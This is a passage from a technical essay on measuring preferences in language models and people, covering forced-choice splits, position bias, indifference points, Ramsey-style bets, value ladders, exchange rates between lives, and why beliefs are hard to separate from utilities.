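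A strategy for expressing indifference isn't needed to explain the car example either. Suppose GPT-4o has a constant lean towards "A" of size $b$, which adds to the difference in value. Let $g$ be how much more it values the money than the car, and let $L(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. It takes the money with probability $L(g+b)$ when the money is option A and $L(g-b)$ when it is option B. The table uses invented values of $g$ and sets $b = 4$.

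| Sum offered | $g$ | Takes the money when it is "A" | Takes the money when it is "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | −8 | 2% | 0% |
| \$3,000 | 0 | 98% | 2% |
| \$10,000 | 8 | 100% | 98% |

Mazeika and colleagues report this pattern. The lean is the same in every row, but it is visible only in the middle row because the model's preferences outweigh it in the other two.

A lean this strong can hide a real preference, so the example shows only that the model values the car somewhere in a wide range around \$3,000. If the model were exactly indifferent at \$3,000, \$3,100 would be enough to break the tie, but the only other amounts the researchers report are \$1,000 and \$10,000.

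Open models allow a more direct test, because researchers can read the scores for the two letters. Averaging the lead of "A" over "B" across the two orders cancels out the difference in value between the options and leaves the lean toward one letter. This lean should be larger on nearly tied pairs if models use the letter to express indifference, and about the same size on every pair if it is a habit.

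Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, provide evidence against both simple accounts. They studied decisions such as hiring and university admissions, and classified models' preferences between pairs of options as robust, fragile or indifferent to separate superficial tie-breaking from distorted judgement. They found that the order of the options could lead a model to pick one that was strictly worse, which would not happen if the model were only expressing indifference. The lean was not a constant habit either, because models favoured earlier options when the options were good and later ones when they were poor. These tasks differed from those in the survey by Mazeika and colleagues, and some models may well use "A" to express indifference in simple forced choices, but a researcher who sees "always A" has to check this for each model and task.

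### When a model may decline to choose

Researchers can also let a model say that it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* did this with 24 models and two kinds of question. The abstract questions asked which of two values, such as privacy and security, should take priority when they conflict. The sixteen values came from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. The other questions drew on 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Each action expressed certain values, so choosing it counted as a win for those values. The researchers call the ranking from the abstract questions the model's stated preferences and the ranking from the dilemmas its revealed preferences.

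In the forced version, the model had to pick one side. In the expanded version, it could also answer "Equal" or "Depends". On the abstract questions, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends", Gemma-3-4B answered "Equal" about 70% of the time, and the Llama models mostly picked a side.

"Equal" fits the indifference reading best, though imperfectly. Saying that privacy and security are equally important in general is a looser claim than saying that two outcomes are exactly equally good. In the dilemmas, the answer read "Both actions are equally valid/invalid", which a model might choose because it considers both actions permissible. A small-improvement test would help. If a model still answers "Equal" after one of the actions is made slightly better, its answer doesn't mean exact equality.

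A "Depends" answer can mean several things. On the abstract questions, it was usually worded as a version of "It depends / I cannot decide". "It depends" suggests that the model needs more facts, which is reasonable when a question gives no details of the situation. "I cannot decide" could mean that the model is unsure what it values or that it has no ranking. The dilemmas give much more detail, so "Depends" is better evidence of a missing ranking there, but the combined wording still allows the other readings. Separate answers for "I need more information", "I am unsure which is better" and "neither is better, and they are not equal" would distinguish these readings, if models use such answers consistently.

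Leaving neutral answers out of the rankings changed how well the stated ranking matched the revealed one. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when both tasks forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas. For many models, the correlation fell to around zero or below when they could answer neutrally in both tasks, because so few decisive choices remained in the dilemmas.

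The rise to 0.7 suggests that forced answers to questions the model would rather decline are poor predictors of what it will do elsewhere. Indifference or a missing ranking could explain this, but so could weak preferences. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so each question had a single answer, and a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. Slight preferences are also the most likely to reverse in a detailed dilemma, so dropping them would raise the correlation even if they were genuine.

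### What undecided people do when they must choose

To interpret a forced split, we need to know how an undecided chooser picks a letter when she must. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) models this for people. The chooser scores three responses, choosing $A$, choosing $B$ and being undecided, and random noise makes her response vary. Let $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_0$ be the probabilities of these responses when she is allowed to say she is undecided.

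When she must choose, she starts in the same way, and if the result is a choice, she gives it. If the result is indecision, she does one of two things. With probability $q$ she resamples, which means that she reconsiders until she arrives at a choice. Otherwise she picks at random, with equal chances. The share of $A$ is therefore

$$P(A) = p_A + p_0\left[q\,\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B} + (1-q)\,\frac{1}{2}\right].$$

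The table shows what the formula implies for four choosers.

| Picks $A$ | Picks $B$ | Undecided | Forced share of $A$ if she resamples | Forced share of $A$ if she flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| 6% | 4% | 90% | 60% | 51% |

A 60/40 split can come from somebody who is never undecided, from somebody who is undecided 80% of the time and otherwise never picks $B$, or from somebody who is nearly always undecided and reconsiders when pressed.

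McElfresh and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group of 62 people could choose to let a coin flip decide, and another group of 60 had to pick a patient. Over fifteen questions, the first group gave 581 votes to the more popular patients, 74 to the less popular ones and 275 to the coin flip. The second group gave 751 votes to the more popular patients and 149 to the less popular ones.

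If undecided people picked at random when forced to choose, the popular patients' share in the second group should have been about 77%. If they split the way the decided people did, it should have been about 89%. The actual share was 83%, and McElfresh and colleagues rejected both hypotheses. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the people who would have chosen the coin picked the popular patient when they had to choose. These people leaned clearly one way even though they preferred not to decide. In the formula, a 71% share corresponds to resampling a little over half the time.

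In one of their examples, two patients were identical except that one had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four. When forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but when a coin flip was available, most preferred the coin. A forced choice alone would show a strong, nearly unanimous preference, although most people thought the difference too slight to decide who got a kidney. Fairness may explain some of the coin votes, since a coin gives both patients a chance, so those votes don't prove that people thought the patients equal.

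People also differ in what makes them undecided. In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several explanations to each participant's answers. Among people who could choose the coin, the best fit was that the options were too close in value for 27%, and that both options were good for 21%. The explanation that neither option was better in every respect, which is the nearest to incomplete preferences, was the best fit for nobody. But the researchers fitted each person's model to only twenty answers, and the patients differed in just three features.

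Researchers could run the same comparison on a language model by presenting each pair many times, with and without an "undecided" answer. If the model chooses at random when it is undecided, the pairs where it nearly always answers "undecided" should split about 50/50 when that answer isn't offered. If those pairs split 70/30 after the researchers correct for the position of the options, the model leans towards one option even where it would usually answer "undecided".

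## Whether the split moves when value changes and beliefs do not

If an employer doubles the salary for a job, a candidate who likes money may still become less keen on the job because he starts to wonder what is wrong with it. His beliefs about the job have changed along with the salary, so the employer can't tell from his reaction how much the money matters to him.

A researcher who improves one option in a 60/40 split has the same problem. If the model's choices barely change, its preference for the improvement may be weak, or the improvement may have led it to expect something bad. Decision theorists have looked for ways to separate these explanations since the 1920s.

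### Bets that hold beliefs fixed

The philosopher Frank Ramsey described the earliest design in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. The design needs an event that the chooser doesn't care about for its own sake. Ramsey called a proposition ethically neutral if any two worlds that differ only in whether it is true are equally good for the chooser. "It will rain on Saturday" is not ethically neutral for someone planning a picnic, but "the coin will land heads" usually is.

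The chooser must also give the event a probability of one half, and Ramsey found a way to check this without asking her. Suppose she prefers a kayak to a bicycle. One bet pays the kayak on heads and the bicycle on tails, and the other pays them the other way round. If she thinks heads is more likely, she will want the kayak on heads. If $p$ is her belief in heads, she is indifferent between the bets only when

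$$p\,u(\text{kayak}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{bicycle}) = (1-p)\,u(\text{kayak}) + p\,u(\text{bicycle}),$$

which simplifies to $(2p-1)\,[u(\text{kayak}) - u(\text{bicycle})] = 0$. The kayak is better for her than the bicycle, so $p$ must be one half.

With such a coin, a researcher can measure how strong a preference is. Suppose the chooser picks the fall in poverty over the carbon tax 60% of the time. The researcher offers her the fall in poverty on heads and the bicycle on tails, or else the carbon tax on heads and the kayak on tails. If she is indifferent between these bets, the one-halves cancel and

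$$u(\text{fall in poverty}) - u(\text{carbon tax}) = u(\text{kayak}) - u(\text{bicycle}).$$

If she is indifferent between the bets, her preference for the fall in poverty is exactly as strong as her preference for the kayak over the bicycle. If she would rather have the bet with the fall in poverty, her preference for the fall in poverty is stronger. She may be unsure what a carbon tax would do, but every bet describes the tax the same way, so her doubts about it should stay the same while the researcher replaces the kayak and the bicycle with other goods.

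Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel turned this idea into an experiment in *Decision Making: An Experimental Approach* (1957). People often favour one side of a coin, so the experimenters used a die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. They then used Ramsey's swap to check that a participant thought the two equally likely. Because people rarely report exact indifference, they looked for neighbouring sums of money between which a participant's choice reversed, and took the indifference point to lie between them. The nonsense syllables and the swap also make sense for a language model, which may lean towards the word "heads" just as it may lean towards the letter "A".

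Finding an event with a subjective probability of one half takes work. *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, 1963) avoids this by assuming that some gambles, called roulette lotteries, have chances everybody knows. In horse lotteries, people have to judge the odds for themselves. The researcher can set any odds in a roulette lottery. Suppose the chooser's best outcome has a utility of 1 and her worst a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between the carbon tax for certain and a 68% chance of the best outcome (with the worst otherwise), the tax has a utility of 0.68. The fall in poverty might have a utility of 0.70 or 0.95. She could split 60/40 between the two outcomes in either case, but her preference is more than ten times as strong in the second.

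This works only if the chooser takes the stated chances at face value. People often treat a fairly high chance as lower than it is, and a tiny chance as higher. If the chooser treats 68% as 60%, the tax has a utility of 0.60 for her, but the researcher mistakes her distorted belief for a higher value.

Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe solved this problem with the trade-off method, which they presented in 1996 in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*. Suppose somebody draws a ball from an urn, and nobody has said how many of the balls are red. The chooser compares two bets:

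- \$100 if the ball is red, \$20 if it isn't
- a larger sum if the ball is red, \$10 if it isn't

The researcher raises the larger sum until she is torn. Say this happens at \$130. If $p$ is her belief that the ball is red, then

$$p\,[u(130) - u(100)] = (1-p)\,[u(20) - u(10)].$$

The researcher now puts \$130 in place of the \$100 and raises the larger sum again until she is torn, perhaps at \$169. The right-hand side is the same as before, so

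$$u(169) - u(130) = u(130) - u(100).$$

The two steps are worth the same to her, although neither she nor the researcher has stated a probability. This requires only that $p$ stays the same from one question to the next and isn't 0 or 1. The result holds even if her belief is distorted, as long as she distorts it the same way each time.

The same bets can measure how strong the preference is between the fall in poverty and the carbon tax. The chooser picks between two bets on a ball drawn from an urn. The first gives the fall in poverty if the ball is red and \$10 if it isn't, and the second gives the carbon tax if the ball is red and \$20 if it isn't. If she picks the first, she prefers the fall in poverty to the carbon tax more strongly than she prefers \$130 to \$100. An urn works better than the weather for these bets, because someone might think that a carbon tax affects the weather.

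In practice, the method works less well when choices are noisy, because each step starts from the previous answer. If the researcher puts the first sum at \$140 when it should be \$130, every later sum is estimated from the wrong starting value.

### Adding money until the split is even

A researcher can also skip the bets and add money to the less popular option until the two are equally popular. Suppose the fall in poverty wins 60/40, and let $g$ be how much more it is worth to the chooser than the tax, in dollars. Let $s$ be the combined noise, also in dollars. When she receives an extra $m$ dollars with the tax, Thurstone's formula gives the share of the fall in poverty as

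$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{g - m}{s}\right).$$

The split is even when the sum $m$ equals $g$, the indifference point. At the start $m$ is zero and $P$ is 60%, so $g$ must be 0.253 times $s$. It therefore takes about \$5 to make the split even when the noise is \$20, and about \$507 when the noise is \$2,000. The table shows the share of choices that go to the fall in poverty as the sum grows.

| Money added to the tax | Noise of \$20 | Noise of \$2,000 |
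|---|---|---|
| \$0 | 60% | 60% |
| \$5 | 50% | 60% |
| \$50 | 1% | 59% |
| \$507 | 0% | 50% |
| \$2,500 | 0% | 16% |

Both columns start from the same split, but the preference in the second is a hundred times as strong. The indifference point measures the strength of the preference, and the steepness of the curve measures the noise. Near the indifference point, the share falls by about two percentage points per dollar when the noise is \$20, and by about two points per hundred dollars when the noise is \$2,000.

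Measuring the indifference point takes many answers. With twenty answers at a single sum, the observed share is typically off by about 11 percentage points. Near the indifference point, this corresponds to an error of 0.28 times the noise, slightly more than the gap the researcher is trying to measure. About 400 answers would reduce the error to a quarter of the gap.

The curve also helps to separate the other readings of the split. It extends the small-improvement test over many steps. Someone with no ranking of the two outcomes may keep splitting 60/40 over a wide range of sums, and over a short range this plateau looks much like the curve with noise of \$2,000. Telling a share of 60% from one of 59% would take nearly 20,000 answers at each sum, so it is easier to try much larger sums and see whether the share falls gradually or stays flat and then drops.

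A researcher can test whether a shallow curve comes from ignorance or from some other kind of noise by measuring the curve again under different conditions. If longer reasoning makes the curve steeper without moving the indifference point, at least part of the noise came from incomplete thinking. If the indifference point rises from \$507 to \$3,000 once the description includes the tax rate, the model's beliefs about the rate had lowered the value of the fall in poverty relative to the tax.

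These inferences depend on two assumptions. One is that each extra dollar is worth the same to the chooser, which is plausible for \$5 but less so for \$50,000. The other is that the money changes an option's value without changing the chooser's beliefs about it. A model that reads "a national carbon tax, and you receive \$10,000" might take the money as a bribe, like the candidate who distrusts a generous salary. One remedy is to tell the chooser that a die determined the sum and which option it went to, so she has no reason to infer anything from the money. A language model may also have no use for money, so the researcher needs to offer something that the model has been shown to choose more of.

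Mazeika and colleagues measured models' patience by offering them \$1,000 now or a later payment of between 0.5 and 30 times as much, with delays of one to sixty months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices to find the indifference point, the later sum the model valued as much as \$1,000 now. They excluded models whose choices showed no consistent pattern from the main analysis. GPT-4o's indifference points closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which a payment after $n$ months is worth $1/(1+kn)$ of its face value, and an exponential curve fitted badly. For example, if the indifference point is \$1,240 at twelve months, a hyperbolic curve puts it at \$2,200 at sixty months, and an exponential curve puts it at about \$2,930.

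Mazeika and colleagues infer from this that larger models give considerable weight to the future. But a promise of money in five years involves a belief as well as a value, because the money might never arrive. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that a perfectly patient chooser can have a hyperbolic curve if she is unsure how risky the promise is. Suppose that a promise with monthly risk $h$ survives $n$ months with probability $e^{-hn}$, and that her beliefs about $h$ follow an exponential distribution with mean $k$. The overall chance of payment is then

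$$\int_0^\infty e^{-hn}\,\frac{1}{k}e^{-h/k}\,dh = \frac{1}{1+kn}.$$

At a given delay, only the sum changes, so the design comes close to holding beliefs fixed. The model's trust in the promise can also change from one delay to another, so the curve's shape may reflect doubt, impatience or both. A researcher could separate the two by stating that payment is guaranteed, if the model believes it.

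### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

The seven-step ladders in *Incoherent Values?* vary the quality of each outcome instead of using money, because money doesn't fit naturally with most of the outcomes in value surveys. The researchers dropped outcomes in which only a number could change, such as sums of money, and outcomes that either happen or don't, such as abolishing the US Electoral College. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the weaker and stronger versions of the rest, and the researchers kept 100 ladders.

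A presentation of *Incoherent Values?* includes a ladder about happiness. The original outcome is "A human is happy for ten minutes." The steps keep the ten minutes fixed and range from a faint flicker of contentment to a happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt.

The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed outcomes from elsewhere on the list, such as saving one alligator from death. They ran each comparison twenty times, ten in each order, at temperature 0. This produced 3,000 seven-point curves per model, and a curve passes the strict test if it never falls. Separately, they had the model compare the steps of a ladder with one another. The table gives the results for the three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning.

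| Model | Picks the better step in a direct comparison | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant upward trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 95.8% → 98.5% | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| Mini | 98.4% → 99.2% | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| Standard | 99.0% → 99.4% | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |

The last column comes from the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which tests for an overall rise and allows small dips. Across all 16 model configurations in the study, 77.2% of curves rose significantly, but only 59.5% never fell.

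The researchers also checked whether a ladder's steps help to predict choices that the fit hasn't seen. For each ladder, they fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the comparisons, with one slope for the step and a separate constant for each comparison outcome, and tested it on the rest. Given one answer that favoured the ladder's outcome and one that went against it, the regression assigned the first a higher probability of favouring that outcome about 92% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the steps, the figure was about 66%, which is above 50% because some comparison outcomes are easier to beat than others. So the models' choices do respond to value, mostly in the right direction.

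However, a flat curve also passes the strict test, because it never falls. A model that saved the alligator at all seven steps would pass. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves rose significantly, and its average curve was nearly flat. Reasoning also raised the pass rate for all three sizes of GPT-5.4 while reducing the share of curves that rose. Some of the improvement may therefore come from curves that became flat. The comparison outcomes could have been too far above or below the ladder for any step to matter. A flat curve would then be coherent, but it would be weak evidence about how sensitive the model is to value.

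The lowest score is also hard to interpret. GLM-4.5 Base, which had only been pretrained, passed on 10.1% of curves, although 87.4% rose significantly. The researchers scored this model from its output probabilities instead of its written answers, which may have revealed small dips that a one-letter reply would hide. They suggest in their appendix that its curves tend to run in the wrong direction, but this is hard to reconcile with the trend test, which counts only rises.

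### What a dip could mean

A model might prefer saving the alligator to one step of the happiness ladder, but not to the step below. This reversal could come from random variation in the answers, inconsistent values, or a difference between the two descriptions that changed what the model believed.

Random sampling can't explain most of the failures without reasoning. At a temperature of 0, a model that replies with a single letter should give almost the same answer every time it sees the same prompt. Its share should therefore be close to 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on whether the ladder's outcome wins in neither order, one order or both, so a dip means that the answer in at least one order really did change. Sampling may explain some of the failures with reasoning, where the text can vary from one sample to the next. Random variation would matter a great deal if the answers were independent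 draws. The paper illustrates a passing curve with shares of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%, and a chooser with exactly these probabilities would show at least one dip more than half the time if she answered only twenty times at each step. The paper's appendix defines two measures for telling sampling error from real dips, but its tables of results include neither.

A temperature of 0 also makes small differences look large. The program picks whichever letter has the higher score, so if the lead of "A" changes from 0.01 to −0.01, its share falls from 100% to 0%. At a temperature of 1, the same change would lower the share by half a percentage point. When the ladder's outcome and the alligator are nearly tied, a tiny irregularity in how the network evaluates two descriptions can therefore cause a dip at a temperature of 0. Comparing the two scores directly, where a model allows it, would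 show whether the failures are concentrated in near ties.

The researchers interpret the dips as incoherence. In direct comparisons, the models picked the intended step 97.3% of the time, which is good evidence that the dips don't come from disagreement about which step is better. A model that ranks happiness above mild happiness, mild happiness above the alligator, and the alligator above happiness has a cycle in its preferences, whether or not anyone else agrees with the order of the ladder.

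We would also expect high accuracy in direct comparisons from a chooser with stable values who evaluates each description imperfectly. As in Natenzon's theory, whatever a model misjudges about ten minutes of human happiness cancels out when it compares two steps, but not when it compares either of them with an alligator. On this account, the model's inconsistent choices come from errors of evaluation, not from conflicting values.

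Changing the step may also have changed the model's beliefs. GLM-4.5 Hybrid's curve for the happiness ladder against the alligator dips twice, between the third and fourth steps and between the sixth and seventh. The fourth step is the original outcome, in six or seven words, while every other step describes at more length how the happiness feels. A model could picture the milder happiness of the third step more vividly and give it more weight. The seventh step mentions involuntary laughter and tears, which might suggest a drug or an illness. Either effect would lower the share even if the model's values were consistent. When the model compares two steps directly, the contrast makes it obvious that they are meant to differ in intensity, so these effects may not occur.

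The researchers tried to exclude such ladders. GPT-5.5 judged every step ten times, each time giving the best arguments for and against the step being a clean improvement before reaching a verdict. Only 9 of the 146 candidate ladders had six clean steps, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones, so at least 91 of the final 100 ladders have a step that the judge didn't certify as clean. The rule for removing a ladder was also lenient. A step counted as seriously suspect only if the result was significant at the 0.001 level, which required all ten verdicts to be against it. The researchers dropped a ladder for this reason only if it had four such steps. They also required the judge to recover the exact order of the steps, but a step can be in the right order and still change more than one thing. However, a judge that has to argue against every step will find fault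 with many good ones.

The paper reports that models did worst on religion and personal freedom, and best on life and species. The researchers suggest that the models reproduce conflicts in what people write about the first two. This may be right, but religion has only one ladder and personal freedom only three, so a few badly written steps could produce the same result.

The researcher could avoid most of these difficulties by offering a 10% chance that a human is happy for ten minutes, then 20%, and so on up to 70%, against a fixed chance of saving the alligator. The description of the happiness would stay the same, so the model would have no new reason to think of drugs or illness. If the model then chose the happiness less often as its chance rose, that would be stronger evidence of incoherence or of poor arithmetic with probabilities.

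### Exchange rates between goods

The exchange rates in Mazeika and colleagues also come from varying the amount of a good. They wrote outcomes of the form "$N$ units of $X$", where $X$ might be lives saved in a certain country, and fitted a utility to each. For every good they then fitted a curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X,$$

which often matched the utilities very well. The exchange rate between two goods follows from setting their utilities equal:

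$$\ln N_X = \frac{a_Y \ln N_Y + b_Y - b_X}{a_X}.$$

Because of the logarithm, going from 10 lives to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. If the slopes $a_X$ and $a_Y$ are equal, the exchange rate between $X$ and $Y$ is the same at every scale, and otherwise it depends on the quantity. With $a_X = 1$, $b_X = 0$, $a_Y = 0.8$ and $b_Y = 2.3$, one unit of $Y$ is worth about 10 of $X$, but a thousand are worth only about 2,500.

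An exchange rate is an indifference point, so unlike a raw split, it expresses the size of a preference in terms of a real good. But the rate depends heavily on how steeply the model's utility rises with quantity. Suppose a model splits 60/40 between saving some number of people in country $Y$ and the same number in country $X$. If the noise in each outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the gap in utility is 0.36, and if both countries have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate is $e^{0.36/a}$.

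| Slope $a$ | Lives in $X$ that equal one life in $Y$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 36 |

When the numbers of lives are equal, the split is 60/40 in every row. The exchange rate in the last row is extreme because the model hardly responds to numbers, so it takes very many extra lives to make up a small gap. Such a rate is also imprecise. With a slope of 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the estimated gap changes the rate by a factor of 2.7. An exchange rate of ten to one may therefore reflect a strong preference for one nationality, a weak response to numbers, or some of each. Publishing the slopes next to the rates would help readers tell these apart.

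The design also doesn't control the model's beliefs, including its guesses about the age of the people saved. Suppose a model values every year of life equally, regardless of nationality, but assumes that the people saved in $X$ have 10 years left and those in $Y$ have 40. Its utility is then $a\ln(10N_X)$ for the first group and $a\ln(40N_Y)$ for the second. These are equal when $N_X = 4N_Y$, so the researcher finds an exchange rate of four to one even though the model gives nationality no weight. The model can also infer different events from different numbers, such as a rescue when one person is saved and the prevention of a war or an epidemic when ten thousand are.

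Mazeika and colleagues measured the wellbeing of particular individuals in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as one. This unit leaves less room for assumptions about age, and GPT-4o still valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It is unclear, though, what a year of full health would mean for a language model, so the model has to interpret the unit before it can state a preference. In comparisons of lives, a researcher could state the age, remaining years and cause of danger in every outcome, then see whether the rates between countries shrink.

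### Choosing between whole lives

Economists who study how people trade income against a longer life have a related problem, because many of their methods ask people to judge small changes in the risk of death, which people do badly. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) avoids probabilities by describing lives that are already over. Each story describes a person's work, family and hobbies, and ends with their death at a stated age. The researchers wrote 28 basic stories and randomly varied the person's income, age at death, period of birth, good health and difficulties at work. They paired the stories into 21,270 choices, which they gave to a sample of Americans and to GPT-5.4.

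The model's instructions began "You are an adult American, over 18 years old", so it wasn't answering for itself when it chose which life it would prefer. Abdel Haq and colleagues want to know whether a model can predict what people value, and they make no claim about the model's own preferences. Removing that instruction wouldn't be enough to study those preferences, since a language model has no household income or age at death. The method could still work for outcomes that a model might have preferences about.

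This design relies mainly on random variation. Whether a person in a story dies at 65 or 85 is set at random, so the reader's view of that person's marriage or career doesn't depend on it, except through what the reader infers from the age itself. The researchers regressed the choices on the differences in income, longevity and the other features, then divided the effect of each feature by the effect of income to get its value in terms of income. If a chooser answers at random 20% of the time, every effect shrinks by 20%, so this ratio stays the same. The split in any one pair moves closer to even, but the estimated strength of the preference doesn't change.

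Compared with the human answers, GPT-5.4's one-letter answers put about 45% more value on a longer life and about 30% less on avoiding hardship at work, but the researchers couldn't reject the hypothesis that the model's values equalled the human ones. When the model reasoned first, it valued longevity at about 2.3 times the human figure, a significant difference. The stories and the stated facts were the same in both cases, so the way the model answered affected the measured strength of its preferences in this experiment. People also slightly favoured the story they saw first, while GPT-5.4 favoured the second about five times as strongly when it answered with a letter alone. The regression included a term for order to keep this effect out of the estimated values.

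The researchers also repeated some questions to estimate how often choosers answer at random. Suppose someone follows her preference with probability $1-r$ and otherwise picks at random. Her two answers to the same question are related only if both follow her preference, so their correlation is $(1-r)^2$. People's answers four weeks apart had a correlation of 0.49, which gives an $r$ of 30%. For GPT-5.4, $r$ was 8.8% without reasoning and 6.4% with it, at the default temperature of 1.

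### Separating imprecision from lapses

This calculation treats all inconsistency as random picking. The noise in the logit formula is different, because it matters most when two options are close and disappears when one is much better. A chooser may show both kinds, and they respond differently when value changes. With $\beta$ for precision (the inverse of the noise scale) and $\epsilon$ for the rate of lapses, meaning answers that ignore value altogether, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

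$$P(x \succ y) = (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{e^{\beta u(x)}}{e^{\beta u(x)} + e^{\beta u(y)}} + \frac{\epsilon}{2}.$$

The table compares two choosers who both split 60/40 when $x$ is ahead by 0.41. One has a precision of 1 and never lapses. The other is extremely precise but lapses in 80% of her answers.

| Lead of $x$ over $y$ | Imprecise, no lapses | Precise, 80% lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 60% |
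| 2 | 88% | 60% |
| 0.41 | 60% | 60% |
| −2 | 12% | 40% |

The original pair alone can't distinguish the two choosers. Making $x$ much better can, because the share choosing $x$ approaches 100% for one chooser and stays at 60% for the other. In a full curve of that share against the value of $x$, the point where the split is even gives the strength of the preference, the steepness gives the precision, and the height at which the curve levels off gives the rate of lapses. A model without lapses would fit the 60% ceiling with a very shallow slope and so overestimate the noise.

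*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates all of these quantities together. Three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, played games in which a player's own earnings can conflict with a partner's earnings or with the environment. In one game, players choose how many tokens to contribute to a common fund. Unlike in a forced choice, the best move depends on what the partner will do, so a model that contributes little may be selfish or may expect the partner to cheat. Abels and colleagues therefore gave the partner a fixed rule and stated it in the prompt, which gave the model and the researchers the same information about the partner.

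The researchers described each model's values by four weights, which cover the money the players earn, how much of the concern for money goes to the partner, inequality between the players, and the environment. Three of these must add up to 1 (ignoring the sign of the inequality weight). This sets a scale that choice shares alone don't determine, so the fit measures values only relative to one another. They ran 100 scenarios per game ten times each to see how much the answers varied, and 400 more once each to cover a wider range of trade-offs. Their model of choice also allows for short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last move.

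To test whether the method recovers known values, Abels and colleagues instructed the models to adopt particular priorities and compared the estimates with the instructions. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. The estimates distinguished opposite priorities well and similar ones less well. When the instructions implied a weight of one third on money, the average estimate in the games was 0.471, and when they implied one half, it was 0.484. A model told to care only about the environment had an average estimated weight of 0.985 in one game and 0.423 in another. Either the models followed the instructions less closely in some games, or the method measured their priorities less accurately there.

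Letting the weights differ from the instructions improved predictions of choices in held-out scenarios, even when the comparison model could adjust its precision, lapses and planning. This is evidence that the fitted values capture something real about the choices. Abels and colleagues caution that joint estimation doesn't guarantee a unique division between preferences and imperfect decisions. The fit starts by assuming that a model chooses precisely and rarely lapses, and departs from this only as far as needed to explain the data. A low contribution that selfishness and poor planning explain equally well will therefore tend to count as selfishness.

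## Whether beliefs can be measured separately from values

With a bet on a coin or an urn, a researcher can change the prizes while the chooser's beliefs stay the same. Most real decisions aren't like this. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient has to judge for herself how likely the illness is, and an observer sees only whether she treats.

Let $p$ be her belief that the patient is ill, $c_{FN}$ the cost to her of missing a case (a false negative) and $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). If she minimises expected cost, she treats whenever

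$$p\,c_{FN} > (1-p)\,c_{FP}.$$

Suppose a doctor treats a patient who has a 20% chance of being ill. If she also believes the chance is 20%, a missed case must be at least 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as bad for her as a false alarm. If she believes it is 50%, a missed case need only be as bad for her as a false alarm. Her decision alone therefore doesn't show whether she is especially worried about missing a case or thinks this patient is more likely to be ill.

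The share of times a chooser picks each option leaves more open, because it gives the gap in expected value between the two options only relative to the noise. Suppose the noise scale and the loss from a false alarm are both 1, and the doctor treats 60% of the time. The loss from a missed case is then 6.0 if she puts the chance of disease at 20%, 1.8 if she puts it at 50%, and 0.8 if she puts it at 80%.

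### Why watching more decisions does not help

Other patients arrive with other symptoms, so it seems that enough decisions should reveal what the doctor values. They don't, unless the researcher knows her beliefs. By Bayes' rule, her odds that a patient is ill are the odds she started with, multiplied by how much likelier the symptoms are in an ill person than in a healthy one. Call this multiplier $R$. She treats when

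$$\text{starting odds} \times R \times \frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}} > 1.$$

One doctor thinks that one patient in five is ill, so her starting odds are 1/4, and she considers a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm. Another thinks that half the patients are ill, so the starting odds are 1, and considers both errors equally bad. For each doctor, the starting odds multiplied by the weight of a missed case relative to a false alarm equal 1, so they treat the same patients, whatever the symptoms.

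The problem goes beyond medicine. Economists speak of state-dependent utility when the worth of a result depends on the state of the world in which it arrives. If $P(s)$ is the chooser's belief in state $s$, and $U(x_s, s)$ is the utility of what an option gives her there, the option's expected utility is $\sum_s P(s)\,U(x_s, s)$. Now take any positive number $k_s$ for each state and define

$$P'(s) = \frac{P(s)\,k_s}{\sum_t P(t)\,k_t}, \qquad U'(x, s) = \frac{U(x, s)}{k_s}.$$

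The $k_s$ cancel inside every term of the sum, leaving only a common factor, so the new beliefs and utilities rank all options as the old ones did. With $k$ equal to 4 for illness and 1 for health, the first doctor's beliefs and utilities become the second's, so even an unlimited number of noise-free choices would not be enough to distinguish the two doctors.

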